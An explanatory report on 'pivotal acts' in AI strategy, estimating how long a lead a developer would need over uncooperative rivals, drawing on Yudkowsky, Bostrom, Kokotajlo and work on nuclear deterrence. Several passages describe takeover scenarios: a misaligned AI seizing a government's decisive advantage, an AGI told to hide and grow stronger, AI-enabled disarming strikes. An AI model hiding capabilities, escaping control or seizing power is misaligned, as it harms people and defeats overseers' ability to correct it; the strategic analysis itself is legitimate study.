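# How much lead a pivotal act would need over uncooperative rivals, and whether a race to be first is likely

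## What is a pivotal act, and why would it need a lead?

A pivotal act is a single action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's position, usually by preventing anyone from building superhuman AI that nobody controls. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the usual picture, the company or government with the most capable AI uses it to end the danger before a less careful group builds something similar. To do this, it needs a lead, meaning a period in which it can do what its rivals cannot yet do.

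Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them at it. Yudkowsky often writes "AGI" where "superintelligence" would be more exact. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check what it does. If alignment fails in a sufficiently capable system, the result may be loss of control, in which the system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. A lead of a few months could matter much more during an explosion than before one.

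### The term and its history

Yudkowsky wrote the idea up in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon excludes ordinary good deeds. Arbital calls the term "guarded", meaning that readers should not stretch it, because people with a favourite project can always find some slight relevance to the fate of the world. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis qualifies, because another group could still build an uncontrolled superintelligence afterwards.

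The article explains the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. AI research is like drawing cards until an ace appears. Each ace is a superintelligence, good if red and fatal if black. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but it would not change the nature of the game.

The first version of the article also counted disasters as "pivotal", so an AI that wiped out humanity qualified because it settled the future as firmly as a rescue would. In November 2021 a colleague of Yudkowsky's, with his agreement, edited the page so that the term meant only beneficial acts and "existential catastrophe" covered the harmful ones. The old usage had made it hard to ask how difficult the easiest pivotal act was, because the answer depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted.

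In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon recalls hearing the term "pivotal act" discussed only from 2020, and more widely after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought that most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition, and that some now used it for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter accepted delay as pivotal only if it came with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting solution. Another preferred a ten-year delay in which to solve alignment, and thought OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world, which they put at about six months, was too short for that.

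### What such an act might look like

The best-known example is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most large AI systems). It comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, where he says he does not advocate the act. Tiny machines would have to hunt down chips across the open surface of the Earth, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of how powerful a system would have to be to stop everyone else. He also expects every real candidate to fall outside acceptable political discussion, so he chose one he could disown immediately. In a comment on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that he gave a concrete example because such acts are frightening and a vague description makes them sound less so.

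One milder candidate is for a leading project to lend its AI to the United Nations to help find and shut down unauthorised AGI projects. The act would be to make a ban enforceable, with governments supplying the authority and much of the force. It is unclear whether this would meet the strict definition, since Arbital classes a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

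A third example does not involve interfering with rivals. An AI works out how to scan human brains and run them as software, and its operators use this method to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would get about 27 years of work done each calendar day. A project that reached this point with a one-month lead would therefore no longer be short of time. The lead needed depends heavily on the act chosen.

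### The argument for needing one

*AGI Ruin* gives the standard argument that somebody must carry out a pivotal act within a limited time. The argument rests on four claims, and critics dispute each of them.

Yudkowsky argues that a company that declines to build AGI leaves someone else to build it, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. If all the powerful actors held back together, weaker ones would still build it later, once the necessary computing power came within their reach. He allows an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

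Much recent policy work aims at something close to that exception. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, has since published a hopeful counterpart with his team. In it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and other safeguards. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that a country that understood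 the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty.

That last answer does not work for a government that believes it can control a superintelligence, because such a government still has a reason to build one first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo defends recommending a deal even to an audience that will probably not listen. The claim about restraint therefore holds only for unilateral restraint and for agreements that leave out a capable rival.

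Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. He does not derive these figures, and elsewhere in the essay the next project arrives after six months, a year or three years, so they are best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. The real interval would depend on how well the leader kept its methods secret, who could buy chips, and whether the leader's own AI sped up its research.

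Another objection accepts the interval but doubts the danger. On this view, by the time the fifth actor has an AGI, the first will have something much stronger, and might use it to catch attacks and patch weaknesses without any dramatic intervention. This would help where defence is easy, but less against a weapon that spreads faster than anyone can respond, and the number of possible attackers would keep growing. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the danger would remain even if every AGI faithfully obeyed its owner. It predicts that if nobody manages a pivotal act, AGIs that can improve themselves will spread until one owner tells his to hide, grow stronger and take over, so solving alignment would not by itself remove the deadline.

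The third claim, which follows from the first two, is that the leader faces a deadline, because it must align its AI and act before the others catch up. Yudkowsky adds the problem of the "first critical try", which is that developers cannot learn by trial and error from a system whose first serious failure kills everyone. He thinks either difficulty alone would be a grave threat by historical standards. His bar for success is low, and he would accept an AGI that could carry out some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does think the problem can be solved, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but they lack the century of safe failures that would go into writing it.

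One commenter under Raemon's post, however, expects commercial pressure to reduce the danger somewhat. Aligned systems may perform better, in which case every developer will want some alignment and latecomers will be less dangerous than Yudkowsky assumes. The commenter does not claim that this incentive would be enough. Governments that can create a monopoly on AGI may also be able to extend the deadline. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that such a project have at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and suggests that pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable. Governments would still have to prevent everyone else from developing AGI while the monopoly lasted.

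The fourth claim is that the leader cannot avoid the danger by acting early with an AI too weak to be dangerous. "There are no pivotal weak acts," Yudkowsky writes. The rival developers do not want to be stopped and are at roughly the leader's own level, so its staff cannot stop them unaided. An AI that could stop them would have to do something its users could not have worked out for themselves. A system that powerful cannot rely on weakness for safety, so it needs careful design to stay safe while it runs, as a reactor core does. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. He says the same of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments.

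This is a claim that something does not exist, and the evidence is an intuition about power plus the failure of a fairly small community to find a counterexample. The claim is plausible for acts that override other people by force, but weaker for acts that help willing governments do what they already partly want to do, such as checking each other's data centres, where a system of modest ability might make a difference. Yudkowsky could answer that governments could already do this without AI but have not.

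Critch accepts that no weak act is pivotal, but he argues that a pivotal outcome is what matters, and that many institutions might reach one through a distributed process without any of them carrying out a pivotal act. He concedes that this would require solving a great many coordination problems. He still thinks it is safer than having one laboratory plan to do everything alone, because of how other laboratories and militaries would react to such a plan.

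A more general complaint in the replies to Raemon is that the idea of a pivotal act encourages heroics. Complex systems seldom improve through one grand intervention. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe, for example, with many layers of defence, each of which stops some failures from spreading. A defender of the concept answers that general rules about complex systems are weak evidence about AGI, which has no close precedent, and that if AGI is an exception, the people who trusted the rule will die. The defender is right that a rule of thumb cannot settle the matter. But this does not show that the help must come from a single intervention, which Yudkowsky's argument also requires. That claim is easier to accept when an actor faces a rival who will not cooperate and is not bound by any treaty.

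### Decisive strategic advantage

People often confuse pivotal acts with decisive strategic advantages (DSAs). In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a DSA as an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A pivotal act is an action rather than an advantage that an actor holds.

Burning every GPU on Earth nearly requires a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because the owners include nuclear-armed states that would resist. Enforcing a United Nations ban requires much less if the strongest governments support it. Running the sped-up researchers requires no power over anybody if nobody interrupts them. An actor might therefore carry out a pivotal act without ever being able to dominate the world.

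A government might also have a DSA and never use it, because its leaders have moral objections or see no need. Or it might have an AI that could defeat every army but not dare to give the order, because its engineers don't know whether the system would stop when told to. Such a government is ahead of its rivals and able to override them, but it needs more time to make the attempt safe. If it goes ahead anyway and the system is misaligned, the AI will hold the advantage instead of the government.

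Writers disagree about whether a modest lead could give anyone a DSA. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against the sceptical view that AI will spread as industry did, through trade and stolen technology, so that the front-runner will always have rivals only slightly less powerful and coalitions will form against it. Kokotajlo described his case as an argument by analogy with historical cases, and at best one argument among many.

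Two questions remain. The first is how far ahead of uncooperative rivals an actor would have to be to make its AI safe enough, prepare a pivotal act and finish it. Uncooperative rivals are actors that will neither slow down nor join the leader, whatever it offers. The second question is whether several actors are likely to race to be first, speeding up and giving up some safety, so that whoever comes out ahead has less time than the act requires.

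## What must the lead cover, and how is it measured?

The required lead is a sum of three periods, and it has to be shorter than the time the leader has before an uncooperative rival can interfere:

*time to make the AI safe enough + time to prepare the act + time to carry it out < time until the nearest uncooperative rival can block the act or cause the catastrophe*

This way of measuring the lead is original to this report. Measurement starts on the day the leader first has an AI that could carry out the act if it were safe, so safety research the leader finished before then uses up none of the lead.

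### A worked example

Suppose the safety work takes 9 months, the preparation 3 months and the act itself 1 month. The leader needs 13 months in total. If the closest rival is 4 months behind and will not cooperate, the leader is 9 months short. Skipping the safety work would barely help, because the preparation and the act would still use up all 4 months. These figures are illustrative, and the length of the safety work is especially uncertain.

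If the leader prepares the act while its engineers are still making the AI safe, the total falls from 13 months to 10. This overlap is easiest when people do the preparing, for example by negotiating with the governments that would enforce a ban. It is harder for the acts Yudkowsky has in mind in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI has to work out something its users could not. A leader that asks for such a plan before the safety work is finished has to rely on a system it does not yet trust.

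Preparation also includes deciding what to do, which may take longer than people expect and might use up much of the lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States reaches AGI about a year before China, and asks what it would do with the year. It could hack Chinese AI projects to sabotage them, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, buy off the Chinese government by sharing its AI, or just enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Branwen suspects that those who favour racing have not chosen among these options. He also rejects "ask the AGIs" as a plan if the only workable plans they could offer are ones the government is already unwilling to carry out.

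The time available to the leader is just as uncertain. A rival might be able to block the act before it catches up, because stopping a project can take less skill than building one. If a rival is 4 months behind but needs only 3 more months of progress to sabotage the leader's data centres, the leader has 3 months. But after a rival catches up, some time may pass before its AI causes a catastrophe, which would give the leader longer.

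The leader can also shorten this time by accident. Branwen expects a public success to make other countries race, since they would then know that AGI was possible and could copy much of the method. He cites the atomic bomb as a precedent, since the Soviet Union was bound to want one once the United States had it. If the leader demonstrates its system in the first month, a rival it believed to be a year behind may need only nine months to catch up.

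Theft can remove the lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) recommends discounting the American lead over China for the chance that China steals the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. If a 12-month lead comes with a one in four chance of immediate theft, the average lead is 9 months, but the actual lead would be either the full year or almost nothing, and the leader might not know which.

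### Which rivals count

The formula uses the nearest *uncooperative* rival because a rival that agrees to stop, or joins the leader, no longer sets the deadline. Suppose the runner-up in the example cooperates and the next rival, which does not, is 12 months behind. The leader still needs 13 months, but it is now 1 month short instead of 9. The runner-up's cooperation has added 8 months to the lead that counts, without speeding up the leader's own research.

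The runner-up's staff and chips could also shorten the safety work. If they cut it from 9 months to 7, the total would be 11 months and the leader would have a month to spare.

The leader needs cooperation only from actors less than 13 months behind it, but they must keep their promise to hold back for the whole period. If the runner-up keeps working in secret, it will reach the leader's starting point after 4 months, and the leader will learn too late that it had only that long. Cooperation postpones the deadline, possibly by long enough for a pivotal act, but doesn't remove it. *AGI Ruin* argues that when the strongest actors hold back, weaker ones still get there later.

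A project can stop competing with its nearest rivals by merging with them. Forethought considers what would happen if the United States combined its AGI projects into one. Pooling their computing power should speed up development and give the country a larger lead over China, which it could later use to pause. A leader that gains 6 months early can delay by 6 months at the dangerous stage and still keep its original lead.

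Several things could cancel the gain. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China would have more reason to steal its weights, and might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that merged its projects to beat China may also find it hard to explain why it is now pausing. Forethought is unsure whether a merger would increase or reduce racing between the two countries, but tentatively thinks it would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power in one project.

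These doubts apply less to an agreement among companies that remain separate. Such an agreement might stop the runner-up from setting the deadline, and China might not see it as a national effort to win. But it would not pool the companies' chips.

### Months, ideas and computing power

The formula gives the lead in months, but people also measure leads by counting the ideas that the leader has and its rivals lack, or by comparing each side's computing power. An actor can gain on one measure while losing on another.

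Even a lead measured in months is ambiguous. It can mean how long ago the leader was where its rival is now, or how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the rival takes as long to make that progress as the leader did.

In Kokotajlo's fictional scenario *AI 2027* (2025), for example, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that by June 2027 make its algorithmic progress 10 times as fast as it would be without them. By August, its progress is 25 times as fast. The Chinese company DeepCent is then two months behind and works at 10 times normal speed, as OpenBrain did in June. During those two months, OpenBrain has made between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent would need between two and five months to do the same if it stayed at 10 times normal speed, and less if its research sped up or it stole some of the results.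 The required lead depends on how long the rival would take to reach the leader's current position, which is harder to know because it has to be forecast.

Computing power is easier to measure than algorithms and harder to steal, because a spy can memorise an algorithm but cannot carry off a data centre. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and DeepCent has 10%. The White House has a contingency plan to seize other American companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. This would have some of the effect of a merger without the companies' consent. OpenBrain would then have five times as much computing power as DeepCent instead of twice as much, but its lead in time would grow only as it used the extra chips.

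The faster algorithms improve, the fewer months of lead a given advantage in computing power provides. Suppose the leader has eight times as much computing power as its rival, and better algorithms, available to both, halve the amount needed for any given capability every 8 months. The rival can match the leader's present system after three halvings, or 24 months, without buying any more chips. If each halving takes 4 months, the rival needs only 12 months.

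*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, describes such a mismatch between the United States and China. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei makes only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips. Yet it puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It says Chinese companies stay this close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

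Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to become an advantage in ideas, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find more improvements. It believes tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Most leads in that range would cover the 13 months in the example. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose supply of chips it wants to restrict, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The forecast also depends on keeping new ideas from spreading, and distillation is one of the ways they spread.

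### The error in Kokotajlo's argument

The argument of Kokotajlo's 2019 post fails because a lead measured in ideas is different from a lead measured in months. One objection he tried to answer was that, during a gradual transition to advanced AI, a project could get far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all the public ideas and its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has more to work with than any other, even if the others together discover far more. It therefore makes discoveries slightly faster, and its stock of private ideas pulls further ahead of everyone else's. He thought that an intelligence explosion would make the gap grow faster still.

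Kokotajlo argued that the ideas would stay private because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. Research might become 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, but leaks and spying would still depend on human beings working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. A company could also survive for years on investors' money without selling its best ideas. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at 30% or more.

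Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), which he wrote for the forum LessWrong's review of its 2019 posts, and he advised the forum not to include his original post. He had shown that the leader's advantage in ideas would grow, but had treated this as if it meant the leader would stay the same number of years ahead.

The mistake is easiest to see by starting with the case in which every project hoards all its ideas. Each project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has, so its stock grows exponentially. If the leader has *N*e^(*kt*) ideas at time *t*, a follower that starts *d* years later has *N*e^(*k*(*t* − *d*)). The difference between the two stocks keeps growing, but the follower always matches the leader's stock *d* years later. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three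 seconds apart. The distance between the cars increases, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first.

In practice most ideas are public. Suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory, and the other 90% from discoveries that everyone can use. It is then as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its advantage in time shrinks dramatically. As a rough rule:

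*lead in years = the leader's private ideas ÷ the ideas its followers gain each year*

Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas, meaning ideas its followers lack. If the followers gain 50 ideas a year, the leader is 2 years ahead. If general progress becomes ten times as fast, the followers gain 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. Even with 120 private ideas, it would be less than three months ahead. To stay 2 years ahead, it would need 1,000. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a 3-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

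Much therefore depends on how large a share of the ideas the leader keeps to itself, as a small extension of the model illustrates. Suppose that everyone's stock of ideas doubles each year. Followers who always have 90% as many ideas as the leader are a little under two months behind. If they have 70%, they are about six months behind, and if they have half, a full year. If the stock doubles every six months instead, each of these leads is half as long.

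This leaves some room for a company to pull ahead. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive strategic advantage was likely if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also found that Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress he had been arguing about, accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that smaller bodies such as companies could. A government can tax a growing economy to pay for a secret project, whereas a company that refuses to sell its ideas may run out of money while its competitors get richer.

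One commenter on the review suggested that if research speeds up and spying does not, ideas will become easier to hoard than in earlier periods. Kokotajlo agreed this would help the leader but was no longer sure it would help enough. He thought a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) was probably more likely this time than in the past. Another commenter argued that the post's central claim still held, since a gradual transition could still lead to a DSA. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said the reasoning now supported almost the opposite conclusion, because a transition spread across many projects tends to shorten the leader's lead automatically.

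A shorter lead may still be enough, however, if faster research also shortens the leader's own work. If everything becomes ten times as fast, the leader that was 2 years ahead and needed 13 months is about 2.4 months ahead and needs 1.3. But if only the leader's safety research speeds up, its 9 months become 0.9 while preparation and execution still take 4, so the leader needs 4.9 months and has 2.4. A shorter lead is most harmful when the work depends on things that AI cannot speed up, such as negotiations between governments.

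### If the power to dominate depends on ideas

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to gain a DSA depends on the leader's advantage in ideas rather than in months. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that a lead in clock time gives the ability to dominate, and that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought a model that used ideas directly would probably be better. He said historical data would be strong confirmation if they showed the necessary number of years falling in step with the rise in ideas per year, but he did not have such data.

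Kokotajlo's own assumptions already imply that a leader needs a fixed number of ideas, so measuring the lead in ideas instead of years does not rescue the original argument. He guessed from history that a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and that a 3-year lead would be enough at ten times the speed. If followers gain 50 ideas a year in the first case and 500 in the second, both leads are worth 1,500 ideas. A leader with 100 private ideas falls far short whether those ideas are worth two years or ten weeks. Acceleration does not help it unless its private stock grows about fifteenfold, and the toy model gives no reason to expect this when nearly all progress is public.

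The concession does change the position of a leader that already has enough ideas. If power depends on ideas, that leader keeps its power despite acceleration, at least until the others catch up. The correction had seemed to imply that the leader would lose its power along with its lead in time.

A count of ideas may also be the wrong measure, since it treats them all as equally useful. Another commenter on the review distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. A project might be ahead in AI research, for example, but lack the factories or weapons needed for a pivotal act. Kokotajlo thought this unevenness might average out if taking over the world required many capabilities, but he was not sure.

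Suppose, even so, that 1,500 private ideas are enough for a DSA, and that a leader has them when its followers are gaining 5,000 ideas a year. The leader could override everyone else, but its followers would reach its current number of ideas in 0.3 years, or less than four months. If the leader still needed 13 months to make its AI safe, prepare the act and carry it out, its lead would be more than nine months too short.

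## How far ahead must one actor be to override the others?

An actor can override the others if its plan would succeed even if they did everything they could to stop it. Overriding every other country at once would take a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Estimates of how long a lead would give an actor a DSA range from a few months to several years. People disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will improve and how fast a leader could turn better AI into weapons, factories and control of territory.

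### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff (the time AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it) with the time gap between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If the takeoff is of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

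Bostrom estimates the usual gap from six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
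| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent achievement. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. Counting the cruder 1953 test instead would cut the gap to about a year. All six cases also required a lot of new hardware. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, and the gap for those could also be several years. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern cryptography in the early 1970s, while academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

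A lead can be decisive even if it is shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which the leading project starts six months before the next. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the AI passes what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do. It becomes a strong superintelligence three months later. The follower is then still three months short of the crossover, and Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

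With these figures, any lead of more than three months lets the leader finish before the follower reaches the crossover. The lead has to be longer than the final burst of progress, but it doesn't have to be longer than the whole takeoff. Five of the six historical gaps would be long enough.

However, the follower still becomes superintelligent six months after the leader. Bostrom assumes that the leader could disable it by then, but a leader that needed 13 months, as in the earlier worked example, would be seven months short. His scenario also ignores copying and theft. He expects copying to narrow most gaps, but he thinks a follower could fall too far behind to use the leader's ideas.

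### Thirty years of industrial progress

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo estimated the lead from military history. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He expressed the gap in Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

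His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made the steamships obsolete too. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. Small, technologically advanced countries beat much larger empires and coalitions. He thought that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

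If progress becomes 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, what took 30 years then would take 3. At 100 times the speed, it would take less than four months. Kokotajlo inferred that leads of this length would be enough for a DSA. He still stood by that inference in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, although he had realised that leads measured in months tend to shrink as progress speeds up.

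The rule supports his original scenario less than he thought. In that scenario the leader's advantage falls from a year to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to match the 30 years his argument relies on.

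A commenter on the post doubted that Germany would have won in 1910, because its army depended on trade and industries that did not yet exist and had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve. The commenter expected Europe to fall as fast as German tanks could reach it, until the tanks ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would either have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or spent a year or two reorganising and then conquered the world. After further argument, he accepted that the commenter might be right.

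The objection matters for AI because a project's software can get far ahead of the physical economy around it. An AI might design weapons that people would otherwise have invented 30 years later, but its owners would have to build them with the mines, factories and power stations they already had. If reorganising production took a year or two, it would use up much of a three-year lead and take longer than a four-month lead would last, unless AI sped up production as well as design.

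The same commenter pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had an overwhelming technological advantage over opponents whose serious weapons came mostly from a war that ended in 1989. The invasion was still a political defeat. An actor that can beat any army may still fail to make people do what it wants. This matters less for an act that destroys something once than for a ban that someone must keep enforcing.

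Kokotajlo's examples also come mostly from countries that were already a large part of the world. Paul Christiano, who later granted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, thought a company's position was very different. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive. He also thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to seize theirs. The point about size weakens as AI projects grow, since one that started with $100 billion would need only a tenfold increase to reach the same size.

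Kokotajlo answered that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He roughly guessed that Hernán Cortés had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income when he landed in Mexico. Three years later, Cortés ruled the region. Members of the reading group disagreed about how much technology contributed, because European diseases killed many of Cortés's opponents and local rebels fought on his side. Kokotajlo thought an AI would find human allies too. He imagined a company using AI to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war. Such a takeover might need a smaller technological lead, but we can't estimate that lead in months from Cortés's example.

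Rivals might also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought they would find it harder to pool AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. They would also have to keep their discoveries from the leader, or it would benefit from their work. Christiano expected the opposition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which a firm that hoards its technology falls behind. Kokotajlo predicted two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. If he was right, none would have a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader would have to be far ahead of a whole alliance rather than its nearest rival.

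### One capability level ahead, or fifteen

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a more general reason to think the necessary lead is large. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. They suggest that people who favour racing imagine that AI at some level will give its owner a DSA over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival only one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too continuous for that. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

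Fifteen levels is only an example, and nobody knows the real number. If each level takes a month, a leader needs to be 15 months ahead. Faster research would shorten the lead required, but it also tends to shorten the lead that the leader has.

The leader's AI may also improve much faster than its military. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Even if an AI quickly designed a better drone, the leader would still have to manufacture it in large numbers. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so the leader might not have the automated factories to do this before its rivals caught up.

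*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a leader might overcome these limits. In its scenario, a country automates AI research and turns a small lead into a large one. It then interferes with its rivals' AI development while it builds a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. It could also develop "wonder weapons".

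A wonder weapon would help most if the leader could make it quickly with existing equipment. Without one, the leader has to stay ahead while it builds factories and then weapons, so its decisive strategic advantage (DSA) arrives some time after its lead in AI. This delay supports part of the sceptical case.

### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can still destroy its opponent's cities when it is losing in every other way. Nuclear powers deter attacks with a second-strike force, which is made up of weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. To override a nuclear power, an actor must either neutralise this force or choose an act that the country would not answer with nuclear weapons.

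Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could weaken second-strike forces by making hidden weapons easier to find and by threatening the systems governments use to command them. The pace of research matters because governments plan their nuclear forces decades ahead. If AI made sensor research 10 times as fast, a submarine designed to stay hidden for 40 years would, after only 10, face sensors that would otherwise have taken a century to develop.

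Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but that a large lead in AI could change that. Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers whether such a strike would be technically feasible and leaves the politics aside. Pimpale expects AI to matter mainly by making known but very expensive military systems much cheaper, and thinks only the United States or China could plausibly attempt a strike. The attacker would need an estimated 2 to 5 years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and a smaller lead would make the strike harder.

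The leader would spend most of those years preparing, which could take up to 60 months, compared with 3 in the earlier example. Anthropic believes tighter export controls could secure a lead of at most 24 months. Even that would only just cover the low end of Pimpale's estimate, leaving no time to make the AI safe.

The defender could use the same years to enlarge its arsenal, raise its alert level, find allies or negotiate a treaty. Pimpale thinks the attacker, with better AI, could respond to each measure faster than the defender could adapt. But Pimpale also points out that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defence against retaliation, and that the need for physical experiments limits how far AI can speed up weapons research.

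Other specialists doubt that an attacker could ever be confident enough to strike. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed two of them for 80,000 Hours in 2026: Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They accept that AI may make a first strike more effective. But an attacker can't test a strike against the real target, so it would be extremely hard to be nearly certain of success. In their view, a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. If it destroyed 95% of a 300-warhead arsenal, the defender would still have 15 warheads.

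*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would probably only delay a country's loss of power if it lacked AI comparable to the leader's, because it could not strengthen its deterrent fast enough. Even if this is true in the long run, it may be little help to a leader with a deadline. If the deterrent holds for several years, a rival one year behind will have much better AI long before the deterrent fails.

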